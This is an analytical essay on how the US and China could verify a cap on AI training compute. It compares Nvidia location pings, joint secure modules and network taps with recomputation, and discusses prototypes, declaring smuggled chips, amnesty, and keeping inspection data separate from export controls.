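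An American tap in a Chinese data centre could be restricted to sending data out through an optical fibre that both sides can inspect. The restriction matters because the tap might see unencrypted traffic, which sounds like what the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fears. A splitter on the fibre would give the Chinese operator a copy of everything the tap sent, and the operator would recompute each hash to confirm that nothing else was leaving. Chinese equipment would also retransmit the hashes on its own schedule, so that the American device could not hide a message in their timing. Chinese taps in American data centres would work under the same rules.

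A network tap cannot switch off a chip, but one part of the system sits directly in the path of the traffic to remove places where an operator could hide a message. A fault in that part could cut the site's connection.

The main burden on the host country is physical intrusion. An unmonitored cable or radio link would defeat the system, so Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which equipment they touch. China's existing arrangement with the US Commerce Department allows only occasional visits, which Chinese officials help to schedule. Those officials might find permanent monitoring harder to accept than software on a chip.

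Taps on the outside connections are also not quite enough to verify a training cap. They could detect a secretly trained model being sent out, but detecting the training itself would require taps on the links between servers, which carry far more data and tolerate less delay. Cankaya also expects that checking only a model's total number of operations would protect too little against secret training, and wants records detailed enough to identify each piece of work.

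| | Nvidia location pings | Joint secure module | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Nvidia | Engineers from both sides, together or in parallel | Each side builds its own computers, and both inspect the optical parts |
| Who controls the keys | Each chip has one, and Nvidia vouches for it | The sealed module has one, under rules set by the owner or several states | Neither side depends on the other's keys |
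| Can it disable chips? | Not by itself | Yes, if its rules allow | No, but a fault could cut a site's connection |
| Does it work on Huawei chips? | No | Yes, if Huawei builds it in | Yes, in principle |
| Does it bind both sides? | Not as Washington uses it | Yes, if both install it | Yes, if both install it |
| What it shows about the cap | How many chips are roughly where | Total operations for each model | Whether samples of the declared work are genuine |
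| Maturity | In commercial use | Design stage | Parts tested, complete system unproven |

The easiest tool to deploy is also the hardest to separate from American control.

### What the prototypes have achieved

To be practical, a tap must keep up with the traffic. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab notebook from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports that one server with a 32-core AMD processor kept pace with a link of nearly 400 gigabits per second when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, reached only about 162 gigabits per second using its built-in encryption hardware.

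The fastest hashing methods in those tests used a secret key. In Cankaya's design, the operator would need that key to recompute the hashes, but an operator who knew it in advance might be able to forge data with a matching hash. Inspectors could perhaps release the key afterwards. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Amodo's server is still some way from being a secure tap.

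Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have tested their device only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They also found a serious theoretical leak. Running an AI model twice does not always give exactly the same output, so a cheating operator could hide information in the differences. At a fully busy site with 200,000 chips, the leak could reach 40 megabits per second, enough to secretly transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could close most of the leak.

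A cruder check, limiting traffic between servers, may be ready sooner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, around 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second sent when answering requests. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore let a data centre serve customers but make ordinary training impractically slow. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method that communicates less often. It cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they concluded that the limit would still work. The experiment used only four chips, far fewer than a 100,000-chip data centre, and better methods of this kind could weaken the result.

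Larger tests have begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that will combine taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site with H100 servers, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. It reports no results from either.

Chinese engineers are largely missing from this work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants at a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley found a treaty-focused verification community in mainland China to be "essentially nonexistent". So even the tools that best avoid American control don't meet Dong Ting's condition that verification be jointly designed.

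### Declaring smuggled chips

A cap works only if each side declares its large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through declarations when an agreement starts. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips. American investigators could use a serial number to trace the original buyer and the distributor, and the company that declared the chip could face sanctions.

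Inspectors could not ignore those chips. If the common estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is right, and they were all H100s in one place, they could reach the cap in about three weeks. Companies that feared punishment would have a strong reason to hide them. If they did, the agreement would be weakest where Washington was most suspicious.

An amnesty would remove that reason. Washington could promise not to penalise a company for possessing chips it declared by a deadline, while continuing to prosecute the sellers. To avoid a rush of smuggling before the deadline, the amnesty could cover only chips that had arrived before the two governments announced the talks. Congress would probably object that this rewarded lawbreaking. Beijing might object too, because an amnesty implies that Chinese buyers did wrong by breaking rules that China does not accept. Both might accept it more easily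 if it were called a rule on the use of declarations.

The choice of tool affects how much a company must admit. Location pings identify individual chips. Taps work at the level of a site, so an agreement could require a declaration of total computing power without serial numbers. An auditor could still learn which model of chip the site uses, because exact recomputation often needs the same model or software that imitates it. If the chip were a Blackwell in a Chinese data centre, the auditor would know that Washington had never licensed it for sale there.

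Some owners might still hide a data centre. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's proposal, objected that taps are useless at sites the verifier doesn't know about. The reply conceded the point and called the solutions more political than technical. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners.

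Other evidence can narrow the gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A single hidden site of that size would take about 290 days to reach the cap, though newer chips would be faster. Baker and colleagues propose six overlapping layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. Three rely on equipment, namely security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These last three apply regardless of who made the chips and need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, especially where the state itself is hiding something.

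### When China no longer needs Nvidia

A check tied to Nvidia's chips covers a smaller share of China's computing power as Chinese suppliers grow. If Bernstein's forecast of 55% self-sufficiency by 2027 is right, Nvidia's location software would miss more than half of the new supply, even if every Nvidia chip reported its location accurately.

Adding flexHEGs to Huawei's chips would require oversight of the factories. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc on site, and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. American representatives in a Chinese factory might also see which machines it relied on and how many chips it discarded, which would help anyone planning the next restriction on chipmaking equipment.

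Taps avoid most of this, because inspectors would not need to know how the chips were made. Cankaya's system could recompute work done on Huawei chips using a fast processor that the American side did not trust, controlled by a small computer that it did trust. Inspectors would still need some idea of how many chips Chinese factories produced, because unrecorded chips could be used to build a secret cluster.

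China's shift to its own chips makes verification easier to separate from technology denial but harder to negotiate. Once Chinese companies can train leading models on Chinese chips, Washington can no longer stop them by withholding Nvidia's, so mutual inspections look less like part of a blockade. Access to American chips also becomes a weaker reward for accepting those inspections.

### Keeping inspection data away from sanctions

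Beijing would need some assurance that a declaration of its data centres would not become a list of targets. The declaration would contain much of the information Washington needs to apply its November 2026 rule on data centres serving Chinese companies. Nvidia's monitoring software already provides records for US export audits, so Chinese officials have a recent example of monitoring data being used to enforce export controls.

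Engineers can design audits to reveal very little. Cankaya notes that a device could leak a single bit through a deliberate failure, and wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. But the initial declaration reveals far more than any later audit, and cryptography cannot hide the location of a large building.

Separating verification from technology denial depends as much on the institutions involved as on the equipment. Daley suggests that a jointly governed technical secretariat receive the reports, which would keep raw data out of the Commerce Department. But Daley also expects export-control authorities and intelligence agencies to help carry out the agreement. If the officials who write chip restrictions also handle inspection reports, a promise to keep verification separate from denial will mean little.

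The promise would also need an exception for penalties under the agreement. Daley lists suspension of market access among the possible penalties for breaking an agreement, and a country caught exceeding the cap would have little ground to object to a penalty based on inspectors' evidence. The promise should rule out other uses of inspection data, such as choosing which Chinese supplier to blacklist.

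### Lift, freeze or keep apart?

Lifting export controls would answer the Chinese complaint most fully. Chinese diplomats object to the restrictions as a whole, although they have not publicly made lifting them a condition for accepting verification. Baker and colleagues, like Ammann and Dalrymple, think good verification could make looser controls possible. But a cap does not strictly require looser controls, because both countries could obey it while the United States still refused to sell its best chips.

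Some treaty proposals would keep export controls but aim them at countries outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which include export controls on AI chips. In the system they consider sufficient, members would normally refuse to send chips outside it. If China joined, that rule would no longer block shipments to it, so membership could bring access to chips. China would also have to help deny chips to others, which would be hard to reconcile with its criticism of American controls.

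A freeze would leave existing controls in place but rule out new ones while the agreement lasted. Xiao Qian's request that neither side impose restrictions just before a dialogue amounts to a much shorter freeze. Washington would dislike a long one because chips improve quickly and smugglers find new routes, so fixed rules lose their effect. The advantage is that Beijing could see whether Washington was complying.

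Keeping verification and export controls separate requires the least of Washington and is closest to Dong's view that rivals should develop verification without waiting for trust. But Beijing could not check whether Washington was keeping them separate. If the Commerce Department blacklisted a Chinese data centre a month after an inspection, it could say that the evidence came from elsewhere.

A narrow freeze would make that separation easier to check. Washington could keep its current controls, and even add new ones, but agree not to penalise a declared data centre over its chips unless a joint body found it had broken the cap. China would get no new chips, but it could declare its data centres without making them easier to sanction. Washington would have to give up punishing those sites for smuggled chips they already held, as an amnesty would also require.
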